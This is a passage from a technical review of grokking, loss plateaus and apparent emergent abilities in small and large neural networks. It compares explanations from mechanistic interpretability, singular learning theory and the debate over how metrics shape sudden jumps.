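The first factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and the second is the clock's score. Modulo 7, the sums 1 + 1, 5 + 4, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all give 2, but on the first circle the first factor is 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre, where the network can hardly distinguish one line from another. It uses other circles to correct the resulting mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza model to one circle, it got 33 per cent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91 per cent right, while the clock model got them all right.

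Zhong and colleagues moved networks from one algorithm to the other by gradually strengthening the attention, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they used the clock. Some networks may combine the two algorithms, and many use neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed the test for circular embeddings.

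How much this damages the measures depends on their definitions. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss keeps only waves in a + b, so it would discard the part of a pizza network's scores that varies with a − b. Much of the signal would survive, because the extra factor averages about 0.64 over all pairs, as calculated from the formula. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* uses a broader definition. For each pair, it keeps any wave across the candidate answers that has a key frequency. Clock and pizza scores are both waves of this kind, so this version should detect either algorithm. Neither version would be reliable for a network that doesn't use circles.

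In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the groups from several circles overlap only at the correct answer. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained circuits and concluded that fixed and trainable attention lead to equivalent representations. The two papers share five authors, so a check by another group would be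 useful.

Even if this is right, two networks can share a general method and still differ in the details that a particular measure detects. Researchers would have to check the measure on each architecture or find another measure that assumes less. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proposes a diagnostic for modular addition that doesn't require knowing about the Fourier circuit beforehand.

### Grokking outside arithmetic

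Another objection is that grokking may result from unusual training conditions. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, looked for it in film reviews, molecules and images of handwritten digits. To produce it, they had to cut the training set and multiply the usual starting weights by a constant. For the digits, they used 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. For the reviews, they used 1,000 examples and starting weights six times the usual size. The review network fitted its training examples within 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000, less sharply than networks do on arithmetic. With ordinary starting weights, it generalized early.

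Their explanation is based on the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. Networks with large weights can fit a small training set in many ways, most of which generalize badly, and good solutions lie near a particular smaller norm. A network that starts above that norm quickly fits the training data, and then its weights shrink slowly towards a solution that generalizes. This delay appears in arithmetic at ordinary starting sizes because the network can only guess at new sums until it discovers how the numbers are related, whereas raw pixels already contain enough information to classify most digits.

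The delay is also easy to remove. When Liu and colleagues fixed the weight norm at a smaller value, training and test accuracy on modular addition rose almost together. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) greatly shortened the delay, and sometimes eliminated it, by restricting the architecture to match the symmetries of addition.

These results are good evidence against expecting long delays in ordinary training, but they are weaker evidence against using exact tasks. The delay is useful because it separates memorizing from generalizing, which usually happen together, but networks can learn the algorithm without it. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60 per cent or more of the table, their networks generalized immediately and still learned the Fourier algorithm. Small networks trained on fresh data can also improve suddenly after a long plateau.

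### What causes the delay

Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking needs both limited data and some form of regularization, such as weight decay. Their networks never generalized without regularization. Varma and colleagues (2023) developed this into a theory, summarized by Barez and colleagues, in which a memorizing circuit competes with a general one. The general circuit can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict, correctly, that a network that had grokked could lose the ability to generalize after further training on a smaller dataset.

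Later work has corrected the claim that grokking requires weight decay, which Power and colleagues' division run had already contradicted. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes many failures to grok to rounding. When a network becomes extremely confident on its training examples, the computer can round the loss to exactly zero, and the weights stop changing. After a change to the function that turns scores into probabilities, networks grokked on the standard tasks without regularization and without the rapid fall in weight norm that usually accompanies generalization. Rounding could also explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks got stuck. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, grokking occurs without weight decay.

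Whether grokking requires weight decay may depend on the kind of task. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) accepts that networks can grok without weight decay when they choose among categories, but suggests that they can't when they predict a quantity. Liu and colleagues' experiment with molecules looks like a counterexample, since the network predicted a physical quantity and its test loss fell late and sharply with no weight decay.

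Where experimenters do use weight decay, there is now a more exact account of what happens during the wait. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, start from the fact that weight decay keeps pulling a network's outputs towards zero. Even when every training answer is correct, the outputs fall slightly short of their targets. For a simple network with one hidden layer and squared loss, the share of a pattern that is still missing after the initial fit is approximately

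2λ / (Λ + 2λ),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, suitably scaled, and Λ is how strongly changes to the weights can alter the output along that pattern. If Λ is 198 times λ, 1 per cent is missing. If it is only twice λ, half is missing. The remaining error is therefore largest, in proportion, for the patterns the network represents worst. In modular addition these can include the waves it needs to generalize, and the error slowly strengthens them. A held-out answer changes only when the correct score overtakes the highest wrong one. If many answers reach that point at about the same time, smooth growth produces a sudden jump in accuracy.

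The theory predicts that halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the delay, as long as the decay is weak. Pracher and colleagues found this relationship in a grid of 7,560 simple networks and a smaller grid of transformers. They also point out that linear models, which learn no new features, can have the same timing. The better evidence for their explanation is that the wave structure kept growing inside the simple network after it had fitted the training data.

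Other work tries to predict the delay from the weight norms of the memorizing and general solutions. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that all 20 runs on modular multiplication grokked, with a delay of 3,320 steps modulo 97, compared with 960 for addition. It attributes the longer delay to larger weights in the memorizing solution. The difference is surprising because, as Power and colleagues note, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The pairs that include zero, or some difference in training, might explain it. The same paper found no delay on sparse parity, although Barak and colleagues had produced one with small training sets.

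Results from single runs are especially unreliable here. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 parameters. Its early runs suggested that there was a hard limit on what the networks could learn, that the number of processor threads determined whether they grokked, and that graphics processors suppressed grokking. All three apparent effects were differences between seeds. The effect of weight decay persisted across ten or more seeds per condition, with networks grokking most often at intermediate strengths.

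## The case for exact tasks: loss plateaus in parity, addition and sorting

Loss plateaus occur even when every batch is newly drawn from a space too large to memorize, so a switch from memorizing to generalizing can't explain them. Because exact tasks have known solutions, researchers can search the network during a plateau for parts of a solution, such as the relevant bits of a parity or the carries in a sum.

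### Sparse parity and the limits of gradient learning

In principle, sparse parity can be solved from very few examples. With 50 bits and a hidden subset of three, there are 19,600 possible subsets. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so 20 examples are almost always enough to identify the correct subset. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset from slightly more than 50 examples without checking the candidates one by one.

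Neural networks need far more. Barak and colleagues found that on small instances, networks learn abruptly after about n^O(k) steps, where n is the number of bits and k is the size of the subset. The O(k) means that the exponent grows at most in proportion to k. If the time were exactly proportional to n^k, doubling the number of bits would multiply it by 4 for a subset of two, 8 for a subset of three and 16 for a subset of four.

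This is close to the limit for a broad class of methods known as statistical query learners. Such a learner can query only averages over all the examples, each with a small error. Gradient descent is roughly of this kind because it updates the weights using an average over a batch. Averages reveal little about parities because the parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of the inputs. A query that detects one subset gives nearly the same result for almost all the others, so the learner needs a number of queries, or a precision, that grows as n to a power proportional to k. Gaussian elimination is not bound by this limit because it uses every example exactly, but it fails if some of the answers are wrong.

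A network that searched at random for the right subset would also take about n^O(k) steps, so the timing alone can't show that anything useful happens during the plateau. But the draw of examples has only a small effect on learning time. This fits badly with random search, which would finish at widely varying times even from the same starting weights.

The mathematical analysis by Barak and colleagues explains where the progress comes from. As an example, a single unit might have 51 inputs and equal starting weights, and be active when more inputs are +1 than −1. Training pushes its weight at position i according to the average of the correct answer times xᵢ, over the examples in which the unit is active. If the hidden subset is {i, j}, the correct answer is xᵢxⱼ, and multiplying it by xᵢ leaves xⱼ, because xᵢ² = 1. For a position outside the subset, the multiplication gives a product of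 three different inputs. The majority of 51 inputs has a correlation of 0.112 with any one of them but about 0.002 with a product of three, so the weights for the hidden subset get a push about 49 times as strong as the others.

With a subset of four, the gradients for the relevant weights depend on a product of three inputs and those for the other weights on a product of five, so the largest gradient falls to about 0.002. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Reducing the error to the size of the gradient takes about 80 examples with a subset of two and about 190,000 with a subset of four, which shows why training time rises so quickly with the subset size k.

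The relevant weights can thus grow from the start while accuracy stays at chance. Barak and colleagues track this growth by measuring the largest change in any weight since training began, which rises during the plateau. Computing it doesn't require knowing the hidden subset. Without the theory, there would be little reason to treat the rise as progress, since weights can also drift. The results also have limits, since training time at larger n grew faster than the small instances suggested, and two of the architectures learned without a plateau.

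### Ten tasks and their plateaus

Parity is an extreme case, because knowing only some of the relevant bits is no better than knowing none. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for plateaus on ten tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and five problems on graphs. For each computing budget, they trained transformers of many sizes with several batch sizes and learning rates, and kept the lowest validation loss, called the compute-optimal loss. No network trained on any example twice, and if a + b was in the training set, b + a was not in the test set.

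On six of the ten tasks, the compute-optimal loss improved little over a wide range of budgets and then fell steeply. Before the fall, the loss was almost constant on four of these tasks, including addition, and declined gradually on multiplication and breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of their distance from a starting point. These curves compare separate runs, so they show emergence with scale. Naidu and colleagues found similar jumps within individual runs, which makes the result also relevant to emergence in training.

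Whether the loss plateaus can depend on the length of the input. In the maximum subarray task, the network receives a list such as 3, −5, 4, 2, −1 and has to return the consecutive numbers with the largest sum, here 4 and 2. Training showed no separate slow and fast phases with lists of eight numbers, but these phases appeared as the lists grew longer, up to 64 numbers, possibly because attention has more positions to choose from in a longer list. An experimenter who tested only the shortest lists would have concluded that the task is learned smoothly.

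### Quiet features

An exact algorithm has intermediate results that researchers can look for inside the network. When adding 3 and 1 in binary (11 + 01), the lowest bits give 0 with a carry of 1, and the next bit can't be right without that carry. Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes to read such results from the vectors that pass between layers, using a separate probe for each position and layer and 10,000 examples the network hadn't seen. For comparison, they trained the same probes on a network with random weights, because even an untrained network passes along some of its input, from which a probe may be able to extract an answer.

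The probes could detect some features before the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues call these "quiet features", and they use "loud features" for those that appear during or after the fall. The carry was a quiet feature in both addition and multiplication. In the maximum subarray task, one quiet feature was whether the previous number is negative. The network learned features at early positions first in these tasks, but in breadth-first search it learned those at later positions first. Features didn't always appear in the order an algorithm would compute them, since some emerged together even though one depends on the other.

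Being able to read a feature from a network's internal states doesn't mean that the network uses it. The feature might be a by-product of some other calculation, or later layers might ignore it. Naidu and colleagues therefore removed features and measured the damage. A probe decides between two labels by the sign of w·x + b, where x is the network's internal vector and w and b are the probe's own numbers. They replaced x with the nearest vector for which this sum is zero:

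x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), the sum w·x + b is 5 and ‖w‖² is 25. Subtracting 5/25 = 0.2 times w from x gives the new vector (2, 1) − 0.2 × (3, 4) = (1.4, 0.2). Its sum is exactly zero, so the probe favours neither label. The control removed a random direction instead.

| Task and input size | Feature | Loss before removal | Loss without the feature | Loss without a random direction |
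| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.030 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.046 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Addition, 16 bits | First operand | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | First operand | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.789 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Addition, 64 bits | First operand | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0032 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
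| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.0121 | 0.0662 | 0.0122 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | First operand | 0.0116 | 0.0116 | 0.0116 |
| Maximum subarray, 64 numbers | Previous number is negative | 0.0046 | 0.0143 | 0.0063 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue of points to visit | 0.0011 | 0.128 | 0.0046 |

The carry results are good evidence that the network uses this direction. Removing it from 16-bit addition raised the loss by a factor of about 40 million, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But the resulting loss was still only 0.031 per output token, which corresponds to a probability of about 97 per cent on the correct token. A network with no information about the carry would have a loss of up to 0.69 on each bit that depended on it. Most of the information about carries must therefore survive elsewhere in the network, or later layers must recover it.

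The first operand is the next bit of the first number, which the network needs for its next output. Removing it had no effect at 16 bits, made the loss worse than guessing at 32 bits, and did modest damage at 64 bits. So at 16 bits, the probe could read the feature from a direction the network didn't need. The bit is still in the input, so the network may have got it another way. Naidu and colleagues also include the first operand in their plots of loud features, so it is weaker evidence about what happens before the drop.

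The addition networks in the table have losses close to zero before the removal, so they had already learned the task. The experiment therefore shows that a trained network uses the carry, but not that the same direction mattered at earlier checkpoints, when the loss was still flat. This matters because the probes read many quiet features less well after the drop than before it, which may mean the network had switched to another representation. The random control is also fairly weak, since most random directions contain little that a network uses. A better control would remove a different feature that the network represents equally strongly.

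Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because a few correct carries don't help until the rest of the procedure is in place. This would explain the delay, but finding features at different checkpoints doesn't test that explanation. A direct test would be to supply a missing part during training and measure whether the plateau gets shorter.

### Changing attention during training

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, did an experiment of this kind on a sliding-sum task. The input is a list of 16 numbers from 1 to 16. The first output copies the first number, and every later output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers modulo 17:

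y₁ = x₁, and yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 17 for i ≥ 2

If the list begins 5, 9, 14, the outputs begin 5, 14, 6. The network has one layer and a simplified form of attention that does not convert scores into positive weights that sum to one. It trains on 256 new lists at every step, and there are about 18 quintillion possible lists, which is too many to memorize.

The network quickly learned to copy the first number but remained poor at the sums. Between about steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell. The network tended to repeat itself during this time, and early on about 80 per cent of its outputs were the same as the next one. Its internal vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel. Excluding the first position, the average cosine of the angle between them rose to about 0.95, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

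Because the task is exact, Gopalani and Hu know where attention should go. To compute the third output, the network needs the second and third numbers and nothing else. Their attention progress measure is the share of all attention that falls on the positions the task requires:

progress = Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over the required pairs / Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention position i gives to position j. The measure uses absolute values because this form of attention can be negative. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, more gradually than accuracy, and was already well above its starting value before the loss dropped.

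By itself, this is the same kind of evidence as a successful probe, since attention could improve early without being what had delayed learning. Gopalani and Hu therefore changed the attention during training. When they multiplied attention to the required positions by 10 from the first step, the network converged faster and repeated itself less, and the average cosine between its vectors rose only briefly, to about 0.6. Starting the change at step 25, 50 or 75 also sped up learning. When they multiplied the same attention by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted longer and the repetition continued.

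Gopalani and Hu also tested whether fixing any trained component would remove the plateau. When they took the embeddings and attention weights from a trained network, held them fixed and trained the remaining layers from scratch, the plateau disappeared. It remained when they instead fixed the component that transforms each position separately, or the embeddings and the output layer. For this task, finding the right attention pattern is therefore a major cause of the delay. Gopalani and Hu leave open why gradient descent finds this pattern slowly. The results also don't show that repetition prolongs the plateau, because the experiments changed attention and repetition changed with it.

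The partial solution depends on the task. When the network had to rearrange a list according to instructions, it first learned to output the right numbers in the wrong order. When it added numbers of up to four digits, it first learned to predict whether the total has a fifth digit. If the numbers are evenly distributed up to 9,999, the leading digits alone predict this correctly about 95 per cent of the time. Copying and reversing had only very short plateaus.

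Repetition may be common early in training because it is easy to learn. In a task whose correct output is the first number repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Networks also tended to repeat outputs when the data contained no examples of repetition. In a running-total task where neighbouring outputs are never equal, the network used only a few different numbers early in training. The main patterns also appeared with standard attention, several layers and a different optimizer. Gopalani and Hu report similar repetition early in the pre-training of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

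### Development after the loss has fallen

A network's internal structure can also change after it has learned a task. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The heads perform separate attention calculations in parallel. A head can produce the next number by attending to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last number produced, and copying it.

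The network trained on a fixed set of 150,000 lists out of about 46 quadrillion possible ones. Training and validation loss did not differ, so memorization can't explain the performance. The loss also did not plateau at the start. With 512 lists per step, the network learned to sort within the first hundred steps, before it had gone through the training set once.

In the next stage, both heads copied numbers from overlapping ranges. They later split the numbers between them, each copying several separate ranges, and the loss fell a little further. When Urdshals and Urdshals reduced the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list from 4.7 to 2.2, this split appeared but did not last. One head ended up copying the whole range while the other suppressed copying, a pattern researchers had previously found in the language model GPT-2.

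Disabling the head that worked against copying left sorting accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only slightly, even though the head's pattern is easy to see in the weights. Here again, the component looks more important when one inspects the weights than when one removes it.

### The local learning coefficient

Urdshals and Urdshals also followed these changes with the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. It describes how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the standard gets stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

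V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the coefficient. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight has no effect, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε. The same change in ε now makes the area only 10 times smaller, so λ = 1/2. A lower coefficient means that the weights have more freedom to change without harming performance, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

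For a real network, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weight settings close to a checkpoint and measuring how much higher their average loss is than the checkpoint's. They multiply this difference by n / ln n, where n is the batch size. With batches of 512, the factor is about 82, so an average increase of 0.1 gives an estimate of 8.2. The theory defines the coefficient only at a local minimum of the loss, which a network in training never quite reaches, so Urdshals and Urdshals trust comparisons between checkpoints more than the values themselves. The estimate also depends on how the sampling is set up.

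In the sorting network, the coefficient rose steeply during the first hundred steps, levelled off while the heads overlapped, and fell as they divided the numbers. It fell even without weight decay, which suggests that networks can move towards simpler solutions without it. The coefficient was also more informative than the rank of the attention matrices, a cruder measure of complexity. In a version without layer normalization, a step that rescales the vectors, the rank fell considerably while the network was still only 20 per cent accurate, whereas the coefficient fell later, when the heads divided the numbers.

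Still, the coefficient alone doesn't show what has changed, since it also fell slightly in a network with one head, which has no other head to divide the numbers with. Urdshals and Urdshals also examined the attention matrices to recognize the stages, and note that they would have missed the overlapping stage from the peaks and troughs of their measures alone. They tested only three seeds for the main network, and the number of ranges differed slightly between seeds.

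### Tracking a transition and predicting it

The coefficient could be a warning signal if it changed reliably before an ability appeared. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tracked it during grokking on modular addition in a small network with one hidden layer. Across 100 seeds on addition modulo 53, training accuracy reached its maximum early. The average coefficient later rose to a peak, then declined as validation accuracy climbed, even though it was calculated from only the training data.

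The coefficient therefore tracks the transition and peaks before it, but this does not yet predict when the transition will happen. In the theory, the coefficient determines which of two solutions is statistically preferable when both fit the training data, while the optimizer determines when the network moves between them. A peak can also be recognized only after the curve has turned, and its height doesn't indicate when the jump will happen. Cullen and colleagues found that the final coefficient grows with the width of the network even when every width generalizes, so no single value could serve as a threshold for all networks.

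The average curvature of the loss, a simpler measure, did about as well around the transition. It peaked and fell along with the coefficient, and the two separated only after the network had generalized. The formulas in the paper do not straightforwardly predict the coefficient's fall. With 1,024 hidden units and a modulus of 53, the formula for a memorizing network gives a coefficient of at most 27,136, while the reference value for a generalizing network is 80,896. These values aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula keeps the first layer fixed and a trained network's coefficient can fall below the reference value. The main evidence that the coefficient declines is therefore the measured curves. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, also reports mixed results for the theory on small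 models. Some experiments matched known scaling laws and others did not.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) makes a stronger claim about advance warning. It builds on earlier experiments with modular arithmetic that measured how the loss curves in directions away from the path of training. Across 43 runs with very different learning rates, the warning time was proportional to the grokking time raised to the power 1.27, so if grokking took ten times as long, the warning came about 19 times as far ahead. The relationship is regular, but calculating the warning time from it requires the grokking time, which is what a forecaster would want to know. Xu points out that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to generalize or might never do so.

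A useful warning has to distinguish runs that will grok from runs that won't, so testing one requires runs that fail. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) includes such runs. On addition modulo 59, a dimension-like quantity, D, diverged between runs that grokked and runs that did not 100 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) before test accuracy improved. In the runs that grokked, D fell below 1 at about the time they grokked, and the same happened with a modulus of 47. However, this pattern appears only when the runs are aligned by the epoch in which each one grokked. When time is measured from the start of training, the pooled runs show no clear crossing, because networks of different sizes grok at very different times.

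## The case that sudden jumps come from the measure or from averaging

If accuracy can stay flat while a network improves internally, a sudden rise in accuracy may come from the scoring rather than from a sudden change in the network. This debate began with large language models, whose abilities seemed to emerge as the models got larger.

### The claim about scale and the reply

Wei and colleagues listed dozens of abilities that smaller language models lacked and larger ones had. One was arithmetic, which BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, measured with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 and LaMDA scored close to zero while the computing power used for training rose by several orders of magnitude. GPT-3's score then jumped at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion. The size required varied between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a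 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion stayed close to chance.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right, could make steady improvement on long answers look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss improved even among small models whose scores had not improved. But they thought the scoring method did not fully explain the jumps, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

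In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed sudden jumps mainly to scoring. They argued that a model's error rate per token falls smoothly with size, and that researchers create the jump by choosing a metric that distorts this error rate. They also attributed jumps to limited testing, because with too few test questions researchers can't detect low but real accuracy in small models, and with too few large models they can't see the shape of the rise.

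Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Still, four models are few for judging smoothness, especially with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

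On classification, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that picking the most probable option is itself an abrupt rule. If a model's probability for the correct one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. On BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's score had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. But a benchmark averages over many questions, so its overall score jumps only if many of them cross the halfway point at about the same model size, which would still need explaining.

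More than 92 per cent of the jumps in a hand-annotated list from BIG-Bench appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. This fits the argument, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use these two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress small photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they instead counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly on single images, but appeared to jump when they had to get every image in a short sequence right. The same method produced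 an apparent jump with handwritten digits. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't rule out real jumps.

### How small errors compound

Suppose that an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of an exact match is

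p × p × … × p = p^L

and the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p).

| Chance per token, p | Exact match, L = 1 | Exact match, L = 4 | Exact match, L = 8 | Average wrong tokens, L = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 13% | 2% | 3.2 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 24% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 41% | 17% | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 66% | 43% | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 81% | 66% | 0.4 |
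| 0.99 | 99% | 96% | 92% | 0.08 |

If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 increases its exact-match accuracy on eight-token answers by less than 6 percentage points. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.99, a slightly smaller change, increases it by 75 points. The average number of wrong tokens falls linearly as p rises.

The effect is similar when loss follows a smooth scaling law. If the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, going from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance of getting all eight tokens right rises from 0.2 per cent to 4, 20 and 45 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets each token right half the time has a 68 per cent chance of getting no eight-token answer right, so it would probably appear unable to do the task. With 1,000 questions, that chance falls to 2 per cent.

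Compounding also affects comparisons between difficulty levels. To reach 50 per cent accuracy on whole answers, a network needs about 79 per cent accuracy per token on three-token answers and 92 per cent on eight-token answers. The acquisition step could therefore be later for copying eight digits than for copying three, even if the network handled each digit equally well in both tasks.

The formula depends on mistakes being independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true. In 999 + 1, for example, a missed carry can spoil several digits at once. If a model gets 90 per cent of tokens right in eight-token answers, the formula gives 43 per cent exact matches. The true figure could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if no answer contains more than one mistake, to 90 per cent, if every answer with a mistake is wrong in all eight tokens. Researchers therefore have to measure exact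 match directly rather than calculate it from the average accuracy per token.

### Log-probability and accuracy in Billa's testbed

At every checkpoint, Billa recorded accuracy and the correct answer's average log-probability per token, which is the cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. Besides the usual acquisition step, Billa used the same three-checkpoint rule to calculate a second one, based on when log-probability passes the midpoint between its values at the start and end of training.

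For every task, log-probability passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50 per cent, typically when accuracy was still between 0 and 15 per cent. Billa presents this as a controlled replication of Schaeffer and colleagues' result, but still defines emergence by accuracy because passing 50 per cent means the model gets the task right more often than not.

The midpoint is a low standard. Billa's networks choose among 41 characters. If an untrained network gives each the same probability, its log-probability is −ln 41 = −3.71 per character, and a perfect network's is 0. The midpoint, −1.86, corresponds to a probability of only 0.16 for each correct character. A network that had learned only that the answer consists of digits would give each correct digit a probability of about 0.10. Its log-probability would be about −2.30, which is 38 per cent of the way from −3.71 to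 0.

The gap of 3 to 15 times therefore results partly from choosing the midpoint. Billa also tried stricter thresholds. When log-probability was 75 per cent of the way to its final value, accuracy was typically 30 to 65 per cent, and at 90 per cent of the way it was 50 to 90 per cent. A continuous measure improves gradually, but choosing the step at which an ability counts as acquired still requires an arbitrary cutoff.

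The choice of measure also affects conclusions about early warning. Billa's main internal signal is RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions the network's internal vectors effectively use. It falls early in training and then recovers. For the same 85-million-parameter network and the same internal changes, the low point came before acquisition in 89 per cent of the hard cases when accuracy defined acquisition, but in only 22 per cent when the log-probability midpoint did.

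### Which measure describes the ability

For arithmetic, exact match is closer to what people mean by being able to add, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Partial credit for matching digits can also misrepresent how close an answer is. If the correct answer is 1000, then 1001 and 9000 each have one wrong digit, although 9000 is off by 8,000. None of the digits in 999 match, even though it is off by only one. Token edit distance measures progress in producing the right characters, which isn't always progress in calculating. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is about what a metric means for mastery of the task, as well as whether the metric is continuous.

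A model can have an ability even when its accuracy is low. If it has a 4 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50. This is useful to someone who can easily check the answers, and if the capability is hazardous, it would be a mistake to record the model as lacking it.

It therefore makes sense to define the ability as reaching a level of exact accuracy suited to how people would use the model, and to treat log-probability as a sign of progress towards it. Log-probability is often better for forecasting, because it can change while exact accuracy is still too low to measure.

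### Jumps in the loss itself

Sparse parity is a difficult case for the argument about metrics. The answer is a single bit, so L = 1 and errors can't compound across tokens, yet Barak and colleagues found a plateau in the loss itself. The weights grow gradually during the plateau, but the argument is about outputs, which still improve suddenly under a continuous metric.

In Billa's version of parity, averaging over tokens would hide whether a network can tell odd from even. Once the network has learned to spell "ODD" and "EVEN" character by character, only the first letter is in doubt. If it gives each of the two possible first letters a probability of one half and the remaining letters a probability of nearly 1, the average log-probability is about −0.2. That is about 95 per cent of the way from an untrained network's −3.71 to a perfect 0, although the network can't tell odd from even. The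 loss on the first letter alone is the useful measure.

Naidu and colleagues also found jumps that remain after switching from accuracy to loss, since the loss itself falls suddenly on addition and other tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports something similar for language models. It tests saved checkpoints on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, and plots the results against pre-training loss. Accuracy began to improve only once this loss had fallen below a certain value. The same was true of the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, so the continuous metric that had removed LaMDA's jumps didn't remove these. Part of the sharpness may come from plotting the results against loss, though. Pre-training loss falls more and more slowly, so the same change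 would be spread over more steps on a graph of training time.

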